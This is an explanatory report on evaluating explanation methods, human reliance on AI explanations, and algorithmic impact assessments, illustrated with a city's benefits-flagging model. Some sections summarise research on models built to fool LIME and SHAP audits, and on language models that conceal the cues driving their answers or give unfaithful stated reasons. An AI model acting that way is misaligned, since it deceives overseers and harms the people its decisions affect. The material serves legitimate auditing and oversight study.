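A serious drawback of retraining is that the tester measures a different model. If the city removed the number of addresses and retrained, the new model might rely on the length of the current tenancy instead. Its accuracy would then hardly change, even if the original model depended heavily on the number of addresses. Hooker and colleagues recommend removing inputs in steps, since accuracy should drop sharply once the last of a set of interchangeable inputs is gone.

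A high score on this test can also be misleading. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, altered finished attribution maps without using the model or the data. These changes could not add information about the model, yet they often improved the scores. The paper traces the problem to the test's bias towards blurry maps.

### Randomising the model

Another way to test an explanation method is to randomize the model's weights and see whether the explanations change. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, did this with methods that highlight the important parts of an image. They replaced the network's learned weights with random numbers, one layer after another, starting from the output end. Plain gradients and a method called GradCAM produced different maps as they randomized more layers. Guided Backprop and Guided GradCAM produced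 nearly the same maps throughout, so those maps could not have depended much on what the network had learned.

In a second experiment, the researchers shuffled the labels of the training images and trained new networks to memorise the shuffled labels. These networks reached over 95% accuracy on the training images but did no better than chance on new ones. An explanation that stays the same after such training does not depend on the real relationship between images and labels.

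Some maps from damaged networks still looked convincing. With a method called Integrated Gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after the researchers randomised several layers, although the map no longer matched the original in which pixels counted for or against the answer. An edge detector, which uses no trained model, produced similar pictures.

The city could shuffle the findings of "error" and "no error" among its old claims, retrain the model and compare the reasons given before and after. If most claims still came with the same two reasons, those reasons would reflect the explanation software and not the model. But passing this test is weaker evidence than failing it, because an explanation can change with the model and be wrong both times.

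### Repeating the explanation with small changes

A robustness test alters the inputs slightly many times and measures how much the explanation changes, on average and at worst. If a claimant's rent rises by €5 and the score barely moves, but the main reason displayed switches from income to addresses, the official would be right to distrust both explanations.

Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, tested robustness and faithfulness on 32 datasets of rows and columns, like the city's. They compared LIME, a version of SHAP, and feature ablation, which sets each input to its average in turn and records how the prediction changes. Their main faithfulness score runs from −1 to 1 and is high if the inputs with the largest attributions change the prediction most when the tester alters them. The table gives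 the range of average results across groups of models with different accuracy, for cases that all the models got right.

| Method | Faithfulness (higher is better) | Change in explanation after small alterations (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | −0.08 to 0.28 | 0.12 to 0.45 |
| SHAP | 0.28 to 0.57 | 0.99 to 1.40 |
| Feature ablation | 0.81 to 0.94 | 0.07 to 0.64 |

The faithfulness score that puts feature ablation clearly ahead is partly circular. Pereira and colleagues note that the method and the metric both work by altering inputs and observing how the prediction changes, so their results are bound to agree. On a second faithfulness metric, which removes inputs in order of importance, the three methods scored almost the same.

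LIME's explanations were usually the most stable and, on the main score, the least faithful, so passing a robustness test does not show that an explanation is faithful. Software that gave "recent change of address" as the reason for every flag would be perfectly stable, even when that reason was wrong. Averages can also hide rare failures. In one group of models, the largest change for feature ablation was 72.6.

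More accurate models did not reliably have better explanations. Explanations also tended to be less faithful in cases that all the models got wrong, especially those from LIME. An official most needs a good explanation in these cases, to notice that the flag is a mistake.

### Using data with a known rule

Artificial data can supply the correct answers that testers otherwise lack. In *A Novel Approach for Benchmarking Local Binary Classification XAI Methods*, Moustafa builds datasets of 10,000 rows and 48 features and labels each row using combinations of 12 known rules, some of which are straight lines and others curves or clusters. The dataset also records which rule and which features produced each label, so the tester can score an explanation against them. Suppose four features decided a label and the explanation names five, of which three are right. It has found 75% of the true features,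 and 60% of the features it names are correct. A third score compares the explanation's ranking of features by importance with the true ranking.

Moustafa has so far reported only preliminary comparisons of LIME with one other method. Another limitation is that the answer key describes the rule behind the data, while the explanation is supposed to describe the model, which may have learned something else. If a model wrongly relies on a fifth feature, a faithful explanation will include that feature and score lower for it. Using a formula that the tester has written by hand, like the three-input one above, avoids this problem because the tester knows what the model does, but real models are rarely so simple.

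### Conflicting metrics

Dembinsky and colleagues found 362 publications relevant to automatic tests of explanations and sorted the metrics into 41 groups. The metrics do not always agree. Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, compared 17 explanation methods on 20 metrics, using images and three-dimensional data. They ranked the methods on each metric and checked whether metrics that supposedly measured the same quality gave similar rankings. For four of the methods, the metrics agreed significantly better than random rankings in only about 27% of cases. On images, a method that uses raw attention weights ranked first of 17 on one faithfulness metric and last on another.

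A developer who reports only one metric can therefore make almost any of these methods look good. Seth and Sankarapu warn that people can also adjust a metric's settings, such as the replacement values, until they get the result they want. Klein and colleagues recommend using many metrics and reporting how much they disagree. In their comparison, Expected Gradients, a method related to SHAP, did consistently well on faithfulness and robustness, though none of the 18 earlier studies they reviewed had included it. This does not show that it is the right choice for the city, because the rankings changed with the type of data and the comparison did not include tables of facts about people.

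In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) argue convincingly that the metrics conflict because an explanation can usually be read in several ways, and each reading calls for a different test. For example, "We flagged this claim because of addresses and income" could mean that the flag depended on those two inputs, that they were enough to cause it, or that certain numbers describe how much each one matters.

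The researchers construct a small example with four features and a score of 20. Removing the features one at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. Explanation A gives these same four numbers, so its top two features are 1 and 2. The top two are features 2 and 3 in explanation B, and features 3 and 4 in explanation C.

| | Error in predicting the four falls (lower is better) | Fall when only the top two remain (lower is better) | Fall when the top two are removed (higher is better) |
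|---|---|---|---|
| A: features 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| B: features 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| C: features 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each explanation scores best on one test. The error is the average squared difference between the explanation's four numbers and the true falls. C scores best in the last column because features 3 and 4 can substitute for each other. Removing either one causes almost no fall, but removing both causes a fall of 19 of the 20 points. The test results are all correct, and more precise measurement would not make them agree.

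### Choosing a test by its purpose

Shanklin and colleagues suggest three kinds of grounds for choosing a criterion: the form of the explanation and what it has to explain, the rules that govern it, and its purpose. They apply these to the notices in which US lenders tell applicants the principal reasons they were refused. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo had proposed choosing those reasons with a version of SHAP.

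Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of available credit together raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but neither raises it alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit enquiries add 2.5, each independently. SHAP splits the joint effect by averaging over every order in which the factors can be added. The short history adds 4 in the half of the orders where it comes after heavy credit use and 0 in the other half, so its average is 2. Heavy credit use also averages 2. A notice with room for two reasons would therefore name late payments and enquiries.

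Yet correcting either item in the pair would lower the score by 4, more than correcting late payments or enquiries would. If the lender had recorded the applicant's credit use wrongly, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone would solve this case but fail in another. Suppose a penalty applies if either of two factors is bad, and both are. Correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so the ranking would attribute none of the penalty to either factor. Shanklin and colleagues leave open how a lender should treat joint effects, but they conclude that a lender who uses the SHAP ranking has to explain why shares of responsibility should determine what the applicant reads.

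Shanklin and colleagues are more definite about which applicant to use as the reference. The Wells Fargo illustration compared the rejected applicant with a favourable profile, at the 75th percentile on every factor. Shanklin and colleagues prefer a reference applicant close to the borderline for approval, because the notice has to explain why the rejected applicant was refused and what fell short.

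By the same reasoning, the city's reference would be a claim that scores just below 0.6. Suppose such a claim scores 0.57, with three addresses, three months of irregular income and a rent of €800. Income accounts for 0.10 of the 0.14 gap between the two claims, addresses for 0.04 and rent for none of it. For claimants who want to contest a flag, the city could also list each correction that alone would have removed it.

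### Models built to fool the tests

The failures so far are accidental, but a developer can also mislead an explanation method on purpose. LIME and SHAP run the model on artificial cases, many of which look unlike real people. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, built models that exploit this difference. Such a model first estimates whether a case is real or artificial. It uses the protected attribute, such as race, for real cases and switches to a harmless rule for artificial ones. The explanations then reflect mostly the harmless rule and give harmless reasons, while the model discriminates against real people. The researchers' demonstrations included the COMPAS data on criminal defendants.

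A dishonest supplier could deceive the city in the same way. Its model might flag real claims based on birthplace and artificial ones based on rent, and the official's screen would show rent as the reason. Later work, such as *SHLIME* (2025), looks for explanation methods that are harder to fool.

A simpler defence is for the city to compare false positive rates between groups on real claims. The trick works only if the model still discriminates on those claims, so the comparison would expose the discrimination even if none of the explanations showed it. Explanations that look clean should therefore never replace a test of outcomes.

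A supplier can mislead people without a trick model if it tries several explanation methods and references and shows whichever produces the least embarrassing reasons. In the three-input example, changing only the replacement value, from the average to zero, moves rent from least important input to second most important. The city should therefore specify the method and the reference in its contract, before anyone sees the results.

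### Do language models give their real reasons?

Suppose the language model that summarises claimants' letters also recommends whether to check a claim, and writes a paragraph of reasons. The tester can't delete an input column, but can run the same letter twice, once with a note in the file that a previous official suspected fraud. If the recommendation changes from "no check" to "check", the note probably caused the change. The stated reasons are unfaithful if they mention only the claimant's irregular income.

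In 2023, Turpin and colleagues planted cues in prompts and showed that language models could be swayed by a cue without mentioning it in their reasoning. In 2025, Anthropic tested newer models, including its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet, that write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. According to *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), the models acknowledged some types of cue as little as 25% of the time.

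More recent results depend on which part of the model's output the tester reads. Many current models produce a working text, often hidden from the user, and then a separate answer. In *Lie to Me* (2026), OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged the hints in 93.0% of its working texts and in none of its answers. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale did so in 97.8% of working texts and 5.3% of answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* searched for keywords and found a similar gap, with acknowledgements in 87.5% of working texts and 28.6% of answers. An official who sees only the answer would miss most of these acknowledgements, so the city should keep the working text if the supplier provides it.

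These percentages are inexact because they depend on what counts as an acknowledgement. *Lie to Me* measured overall faithfulness at 69.7% with a language model as judge and 82.6% with an automated pipeline based partly on text patterns. The two methods differed by 43 percentage points on hints that encouraged the model to agree with the user. A keyword search has a further weakness, since a model can mention a hint only to reject it.

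*Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) tests stated reasons by comparing the reasoning a model gives when it answers the same question in opposite ways under different conditions. After the researchers removed the model's statements about what had decided the matter, the reasoning in these pairs was 96% as similar as in pairs with the same answer. GPT-4o was the only model whose reasoning clearly changed along with its answer. If nearly the same argument can lead to opposite answers, it probably isn't what decides between them. The evidence is not conclusive, though, because changing one step in a long argument can reverse the conclusion without changing the rest of the text.

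### Scoring explanations by what they predict

Tests with planted cues become less useful as models improve, because testers have nothing to score when a model ignores every cue. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) propose testing whether reading an explanation makes someone better at predicting what the model will do in similar cases, as it should if the explanation is faithful. This test doesn't depend on tricking the model.

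A model first answers a question about, say, a patient's risk of heart disease, and explains its answer. The researchers then pick a similar patient, who differs in at most two features, from the same dataset. A second model predicts how the first will answer for this patient, once without seeing the explanation and once with it. Finally, the first model answers, and the researchers check both predictions. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

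gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise the accuracy of the predictions from 80% to 86%, the gain is 0.06 / 0.20, or 30%. A gain of 100% would mean perfect prediction, and a negative gain would mean that the explanations made the predictions less accurate.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets. Every model's explanations helped, with gains of 11% to 37%. The average gain was 43% for diabetes questions and 6% for moral dilemmas. Larger models did better than very small ones, but there was no clear trend above a modest size. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) reports a similar test with human readers as well as language models.

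An explanation might improve predictions without describing the model's own reasoning, because any sensible account of heart disease could help. The researchers therefore replaced each model's explanation with one from a model in a different family (Gemini 3 instead of GPT-5, for example) that had given the same answer. The gain fell by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, including a fall from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 family. Models seem to have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack, as the researchers conclude. But around nine-tenths of the gain remained when another model wrote the explanation, so most of it didn't require that knowledge.

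Between 5% and 15% of the explanations, depending on the model, led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue and explained that, with equal numbers, it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. The stated principle had concealed a preference for sparing women, which a matched-case fairness test would have revealed directly.

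That example was not typical. When the models predicted people's incomes, changing a person's education or occupation made misleading explanations more common, but changing their sex, race or age did not. The models seem to have struggled mainly to describe how they used the most relevant facts. The score is also an average over cases in which the models had no obvious reason to hide anything, so a city could not rely on it to catch a model that did.

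### Checking reasons one at a time

An evaluator can also check each claim in an explanation before anyone reads it. Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, built a system in which a language model drafts an explanation of another model's decision and splits it into claims. To test a claim that a certain fact drove the decision, the system changes that fact and runs the other model again. It removes or rewrites claims that fail, and leaves out or qualifies those it can't settle.

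The researchers tried this on programs that play a survival game. A separate language model used each explanation to predict what the program would do in edited situations. When the system had checked its claims, about 46% of the predictions were right, compared with 20% for the best alternative. When the model that wrote the explanation reflected on its draft without running any tests, 18% were right. Nearly all written explanations scored above 0.95 out of 1 for fluency, whether or not they were faithful.

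The advantage didn't clearly carry over to three familiar tabular datasets, where the system performed about as well as earlier systems. Kim and colleagues suspect those datasets are a poor test. A language model may already know which facts usually go with diabetes, for example, and can predict another model's answers without learning anything from the explanation. Mayne and colleagues reduce this problem by subtracting the accuracy of predictions made without the explanation from the accuracy of those made with it.

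The imagined city could check the two reasons on the official's screen in the same way. If the claimant had the average number of addresses, the three-input model's score would fall from 0.71 to 0.59, and with the average amount of irregular income it would fall to 0.51. Either change would have removed the flag, so both reasons pass the check. An average rent would lower the score only to 0.68, so the screen should not list rent as a reason that decided the flag. Checking two reasons for each of the year's 1,500 flags would take 3,000 extra runs, which needs very little computing for a model of this size. The city should secure the right to run the model on edited claims before it signs the contract.

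## Do explanations help people catch errors and contest decisions?

A faithful explanation can still be useless to the person who reads it. The two reasons on the official's screen, four addresses in three years and five months of irregular income, did raise the claim's score. But the official has to decide whether the claim contains an error, and many people who move often and earn irregularly fill in the form correctly. Finding out whether such reasons help requires giving them to people and seeing what they decide.

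### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, distinguish three levels of evaluation. Functionally grounded evaluation requires the fewest resources and involves no human participants. The evaluator scores the explanation with a formula, for example by counting the inputs it mentions or running a deletion test for faithfulness. This method makes most sense once experiments with people have shown that the formula measures something useful.

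In a human-grounded evaluation, real people do a simplified task. Members of the public might choose the better of two explanations, use an explanation to predict the model's output, or say what change would reverse that output. In an application-grounded evaluation, real users do the real task, so the city's officials would rule on claims. This costs the most and provides the strongest evidence. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend comparing the software's explanations with ones written by people, such as a colleague's note on the file.

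Results on a simplified task may not carry over to the real one. For example, someone who can predict what a model will do may be no better at judging when to overrule it. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) warn in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* against relying on simplified tasks or people's own opinions to evaluate explanations.

### Building a user study

A useful study randomly assigns participants to at least three groups. The first group judges cases without AI, the second sees the model's output, and the third sees the output with an explanation. Without the second group, the evaluator might credit the explanation with an improvement that came from the output alone.

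The evaluator also needs cases with known answers, including some that the model got wrong. *Explainability in Focus* (Stumpf, Teso and Daly, 2025) reports on a seminar that produced several such study designs. One, on medical images, has only 3 wrong outputs among 20 cases, because participants who see many mistakes soon stop trusting the system. In another, nurses decide which patient should get the only free intensive-care bed. They first choose without the AI, then see its ranking and can change their minds, which shows how much the advice influenced them.

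Overreliance means accepting an output that is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting one that is right. The evaluator should report accuracy separately for right and wrong outputs, because a single figure can hide a rise in overreliance. When people estimate a number, the evaluator can also measure how far they move towards the model:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (model's estimate − first estimate)

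If someone first values an apartment at $800,000, sees the model's estimate of $1,000,000 and settles on $900,000, they have given the advice a weight of 0.5.

Stumpf and colleagues distinguish stated trust, which questionnaires can measure, from reliance, which is what people actually do. An official in a hurry may follow a model without trusting it.

### Higher trust without more errors caught

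Suppose the city runs a study with 90 officials in three groups of 30. Each official judges the same 20 past claims, all flagged by the model. Sixteen of the claims contain an error and four do not, so each group makes 480 decisions on correctly flagged claims and 120 on wrongly flagged ones. The first group doesn't know that a model flagged the claims.

| | No AI | Flag alone | Flag with reasons |
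|---|---|---|---|
| Right flags confirmed | 336 of 480 (70%) | 408 of 480 (85%) | 456 of 480 (95%) |
| Mistaken flags caught | 84 of 120 (70%) | 48 of 120 (40%) | 36 of 120 (30%) |
| All decisions that were correct | 420 of 600 (70%) | 456 of 600 (76%) | 492 of 600 (82%) |
| Average trust in the model, from 1 to 7 | – | 4.1 | 5.3 |

Officials who saw the supplier's reasons caught fewer mistaken flags than those who saw the flag alone (30% against 40%), even though the supplier could advertise that its reasons raise both trust and accuracy. Officials who saw the reasons seem to have agreed with the model more often whether or not it was right. The difference in mistakes caught could be due to chance (z is about 1.6, even if every decision counts as independent), so the study doesn't prove that the reasons did harm, but it also gives no sign that they helped anyone spot a mistake.

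Accuracy rose only because 80% of the flags in the study were right, compared with 40% in the city's actual caseload. If officials judged correct and mistaken flags as accurately as they did in the study, they would get 58% of the city's flagged claims right with the flag alone and 56% with the reasons. They would do best, at 70%, if they didn't know a claim had been flagged, which is how the DWP handles its referrals. But officials who saw that many mistaken flags would probably become more sceptical, so the city should run the study with about 12 mistaken flags in 20, even if that reduces trust.

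### What experiments have found

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with a model's help. In the first, everyone who had a model saw the same predictions, but only some saw the formula behind them, which used either two or eight facts about each apartment. People who saw the two-fact formula were the best at predicting the model's output. But they did not follow the model more closely than others did when following it would have made them more accurate.

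The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model priced them far too high. People who could see the formula were less likely to correct these mistakes than people who saw only the predictions. The researchers suspected that the extra detail in the formula distracted people from the odd layout.

In other studies that had seemed more encouraging, the AI was usually much better at the task than the people were, as Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noted in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time, the AI 87%, and people with the AI's help 75%. In the nutrition task that Buçinca and colleagues used, the figures were 46%, 75% and 74%. Anything that persuades people to agree with a much better AI will raise their scores, whether or not they understand it.

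Bansal and colleagues chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Their 1,626 participants judged beer reviews, book reviews and law-school admission questions. People with the AI's help did better than either people or the AI alone, but adding explanations did not significantly improve results over showing the AI's confidence. Explanations often made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects nearly cancelled out. Human experts wrote some of the explanations, so better writing alone may not solve the problem.

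*Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl, 2022) cites a 2022 meta-study suggesting that explanations did not significantly improve accuracy in most experiments. Letting people discuss the output with a chatbot doesn't clearly help either. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025), people who trusted the system more also followed it more, including when they should have kept their own answer, and were not significantly more accurate.

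The experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Bansal and their colleagues used paid online participants. The results might not apply to benefits officials, who know the rules, handle hundreds of cases and may have to justify a decision to a superior. Experience could make officials better at spotting a bad reason, or a heavy workload could make them more tempted to agree with the model. The city would have to test its own officials to find out.

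### Do explanations reveal discrimination?

People notice discrimination when an explanation states it openly. In *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023), participants rated hiring decisions as more unfair when the stated reason was discriminatory than when it was the applicant's experience or when no reason was given. But the researchers point out that real employers would avoid giving a discriminatory reason because it would expose them to prosecution.

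In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023) asked 350 people to predict which loan applicants would repay on time, with help from a model that approved 60% of the men and 40% of the women in the sample shown to them. Some participants saw each applicant's gender, while others saw the applicant's university, which was a proxy for gender because some of the universities were women's colleges.

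Explanations that showed how much each fact contributed made people more likely to call the model unfair when gender was one of the facts. They made no significant difference when the bias came through the university. In both cases, people who saw explanations approved fewer women, so the explanations made their decisions less equal even when they helped people see the problem. (They also made decisions more accurate, but the researchers had built a gender gap into the data that defined the right answers.)

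The researchers then told participants that the model had failed the four-fifths rule, and told some of them which universities had mostly female students. Among participants who had the university version with explanations, this information made them more likely to recognise the unfairness and more willing to approve women. The notice also said that decision makers should follow the four-fifths rule, so some participants may have been doing what they thought was expected. Still, the result suggests that the city's officials need more than "four addresses in three years". They could be told that people born abroad move more often and that the model wrongly flags them more than twice as often as native-born claimants.

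Explanations can also make outcomes more or less equal without improving people's judgment. Schoeffer and colleagues asked people to decide whether short biographies described professors or teachers. Everyone who saw explanations got the same recommendations, but the explanations highlighted either gendered words or job-related ones. People who saw gendered words highlighted overrode more of the stereotyped recommendations, including correct ones, which shrank the gap in errors between men's and women's biographies. The gap grew among people who saw job-related words highlighted. Neither group was better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones than people who saw no explanations.

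A supplier could exploit this by showing only reasons that look relevant. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) built a model that predicted that every Black man would fail the bar exam, the test for becoming a lawyer, and that everyone else would pass. They showed 83 people eight of its predictions with varying amounts of accurate but unhelpful detail. For instance, some participants learned that the model was 93.7% accurate, but not that predicting a pass for everyone would have been 94.8% accurate.

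People who saw all the details accepted 89.3% of the model's mistakes, compared with 75.3% for the other participants. They also trusted the model more than people who saw the least detail. In the group with the least detail, 12 of 28 people mentioned a problem with race or gender, more than in either of the other groups. Nobody worked out the model's rule. The researchers had deliberately left out measures that would have exposed it, so the experiment shows how a selective explanation can mislead people but doesn't test the effect of a complete one.

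Image explanations have done no better. Rodrigues, Ehinger and colleagues (2025), in *Do explanations expose bias?*, showed 40 people heatmaps from pairs of face-recognition models, one fair and one biased. In pairs with one of the biased models, people picked the fair model 52.8% of the time, close to chance. In pairs with the other, they picked the biased model 58.1% of the time.

More faithful explanations would not necessarily solve this. *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (2025) tested whether explanations of hate-speech detectors revealed racial bias, and found no clear link between how faithful the explanations were and how well they revealed the bias. Comparing cases may help more. According to Goyal and colleagues' summary, *Explaining Models* (2019) found that explanations of individual cases helped people notice unfair differences between those cases.

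### Can the people affected use the reasons?

Reasons are most useful to a claimant when the city has a fact wrong. Suppose the city recorded five months of irregular income for the claimant who scored 0.71 in the three-input model, but she had only two. Her correct score would be 0.56, and she could get the flag removed by sending in her payslips. If the city had instead recorded one address too many, correcting it would lower her score only to 0.67, and she would still face a check.

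Many wrongly flagged claimants have no such mistake to correct, because the model produced the wrong result from accurate data about them. They need to know what evidence would show that their claim is correct, and they need someone with the power to lift the flag. They also need a quick answer, because a four-week appeal would not shorten a three-week delay.

Some reasons are facts that nobody can change. Fahimi, State and Kasirzadeh, in *From Explaining to Diagnosing*, discuss an Austrian model that predicted jobseekers' chances of finding work and lowered the score for being female, having care duties or lacking European citizenship. Only people with medium chances got support. A woman who learned this could not correct her sex, but she could challenge the decision to use it, or argue that people with poor chances should get more help. Fahimi and colleagues see explanations as a possible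 starting point for legal claims and other challenges, provided that people receive them and have the resources to act. (Whether the law entitles anyone to an explanation is a separate question.)

Giving people reasons might even discourage them from contesting a bad decision. According to *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025), people are more likely to see a decision as fair if they get clear, individual reasons for it. That is good when the decision is fair, but a well-written letter could also persuade a claimant to give up contesting an unfair one. Some people may also get worse explanations than others. *Gender Bias in Explainability* (2025) found that the quality of explanations for language models differed by gender even when the models showed no significant bias.

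Ratings of fairness therefore can't show whether people can contest decisions. The city could measure this directly by sending reasons to a random half of flagged claimants and a plain notice to the rest. Suppose each half includes 450 people with correct claims, and 90 of those given reasons have the flag lifted within a week, compared with 45 of the others. The reasons would have doubled the share of wrongly flagged people cleared within a week, from 10% to 20%, though 80% would still be waiting. The city should also count how many people with incorrect claims had their flags lifted, in case they mainly learned from the reasons what to say.

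Even a good letter reaches only people who know there was a decision to contest. Stumpf and colleagues note that people harmed by a system are usually left out of audits, often because they never realise it affected them.

### Explanations that make checking cheap

Defenders reply that explanations help when they make an answer easy to check. Solving a maze takes time, but anyone can quickly follow a marked route and see whether it hits a wall. People often accept an AI's answer because checking it would take as much work as doing the task themselves, so an explanation that cuts this work should reduce overreliance. Goyal and colleagues list several studies in which explanations helped, including *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023).

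This seems right, and it would explain many of the disappointing results. An explanation such as "Irregular income added 0.25 to the score" doesn't help an official check a claim. If the explanation is instead "The March bank statement shows a payment of €900 that is not on the form", the official can look at the statement and may find that the payment was a loan from a relative.

The apartment experiments offer some indirect support. In the fourth, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues showed some participants a note pointing out the apartments with unusual layouts, and the disadvantage of seeing the formula essentially disappeared. But the note described the apartment, not the model, and it only brought people who saw the formula level with those who didn't. People who saw the formula also corrected mistakes better in the third experiment, in which they made their own estimate before seeing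 the model's. The city could likewise ask officials for a first opinion before showing them the reasons.

An explanation that is easy to read doesn't necessarily make the answer easy to check. Carton, Mei and Resnick (2020), in *Feature-Based Explanations Don't Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity*, found that explanations reduced the mental effort of reviewing posts but had no significant effect on accuracy. Showing evidence on both sides may help. In a pilot by Bansal and colleagues, highlighting words that supported the AI's second choice as well as its first reduced overreliance, though people did slightly better overall when they saw only the words for its first choice. The city's screen could show the payment missing from the form next to the 11 months in which the claimant's statements and form agreed.

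## What does an algorithmic impact assessment involve?

An organisation uses an AIA to decide whether and how to use a system. The imagined city knows that its model has a false positive rate of 18% for foreign-born claimants and 8% for native-born ones, and it has seen no sign that the supplier's reasons help officials spot mistaken flags. These results don't settle whether to launch the model, because someone still has to work out how a mistaken flag affects a household, decide how much of that harm is acceptable, and take responsibility for the decision.

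### The common steps

Published methods differ in detail, but most include some version of the same ten steps. The table shows who might carry them out in the city.

| Step | Who does it | What it should rest on |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether an assessment is needed | Project manager and lawyers | The planned use and the law |
| Describe the system and its purpose | Project manager and supplier | Technical documents, the contract, the threshold |
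| Identify the people affected | Benefits staff | Case records, population statistics |
| Consult them | Benefits staff or an outside organisation | Notes that participants have checked |
| List possible harms | The whole team | Complaints, past appeals, the consultation |
| Rate each harm | The whole team, with the testers | Fairness tests, explanation tests, user studies |
| Choose measures | Managers and supplier | New tests of the changed system |
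| Decide whether to proceed | A senior official with the power to cancel | The harms that remain after the measures |
| Publish | Project manager | The full assessment, including bad results |
| Review | Benefits staff and testers | Monthly error rates, appeals, changes to the model |

The international guidance covers many of the same topics. ISO/IEC 42005:2025, which two international standards bodies published in May 2025, advises organisations on when to assess an AI system's effects on people and society, whom to make responsible, and how to record and review the results. The record should cover the data, the model, the setting, the expected benefits and harms, and foreseeable misuse. The document contains only recommendations, and each organisation sets its own rating scales and limits, so the city could follow all of it and still accept a false positive rate of 18%.

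### From the first question to a list of harms

An organisation can avoid an assessment if the rules apply narrowly, as New York's audit law does. Canada's federal rules are much broader. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, they cover any system that makes or supports an administrative decision at any point, even if an officer makes the final decision. This definition would cover the city's model, even though the model only chooses which claims an official looks at.

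Screening questions can help where the rules are unclear. The DPD en xarxa's *DPIA-FRIA Model Template*, a Catalan form, starts with questions about whether the AI could affect anyone's fundamental rights, whether EU law prohibits its use, and whether a less intrusive method would achieve the same result. The last question is easy to skip once a team has a supplier in mind. The city might find that a clearer claim form would prevent more errors than the model would detect, and so have no reason to buy the model.

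The description of the system has to be specific enough for someone else to check. "A tool to reduce fraud" is too vague, because most errors on benefit forms may be honest mistakes and some leave the claimant underpaid. A better description would give the inputs, the label the model learned to predict, the threshold of 0.6, what the official sees, and what happens to the claimant's money in the meantime. The supplier has to provide some of this information.

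The system affects more people than the 10,000 claimants. Children go without things they need when their parents' benefit stops, and landlords may get their rent late. Officials have to review 1,500 flags a year, and people who never claim because they fear an investigation won't appear in the city's records.

For each harm on the list, assessors should then state what happens, to whom, and how. "Bias" is too vague to rate, but they can measure a harm described as "Foreign-born claimants with correct claims wait an average of 2.1 days longer for their money than native-born ones, because the model flags them more often."

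### From ratings to a decision

The earlier tests matter most when the team rates the harms. The fairness test gives the likelihood of a wrongful check, and the other tests show how far the city can rely on its safeguards. If officials catch 30% of mistaken flags, human review is a weak safeguard because it misses the other 70%. An appeal is also a weak safeguard if the explanation is unfaithful, because claimants would be contesting the wrong reasons.

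The team has to judge how bad it is for someone to miss the rent, because no test measures this. To do so, it needs case records, research on debt, or the accounts of people who have been through a check.

The team should also have evidence that a measure works before it lowers any rating. For example, if the supplier retrains the model to close the gap between the groups, the team should first repeat the fairness test on the new version. The senior official can then approve the launch, refuse it, or approve it with conditions. A useful condition includes a number, a date and a consequence, for example that the city will switch the model off if the false positive rate for foreign-born claimants is above 10% after six months.

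An algorithmic impact assessment has to involve several specialists. The Catalan Data Protection Authority's *Global Awards Entry Form 2025* (2025) recommends teams that combine knowledge of AI, fundamental rights and risk management. In Canada, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tells departments to involve their privacy office and diversity specialists, and to consult lawyers from the concept stage, before they develop or buy anything. Departments publish the final result in English and French on a government website. They have to review it on a schedule, and might do so more often if the system handles many cases or has a high impact rating.

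### Canada's questionnaire

Canadian departments rate a system by answering a questionnaire. The version dated 28 May 2026 has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points altogether, and the system's total on them is its raw impact score. The last column of the table shows how the city's model might score.

| Risk area | Questions | Maximum points | City's model (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
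| Project | 10 | 22 | 12 |
| System | 9 | 17 | 7 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | 8 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | 30 |
| Data | 16 | 55 | 25 |
| Raw impact score | 65 | 169 | 90 |

The impact questions cover effects on people's rights, dignity, health and finances, how long those effects last, and whether they are reversible. They also cover how well the system works for people of different backgrounds, which a fairness test would help answer. Under "algorithm", departments say whether the system can produce explanations of its outputs.

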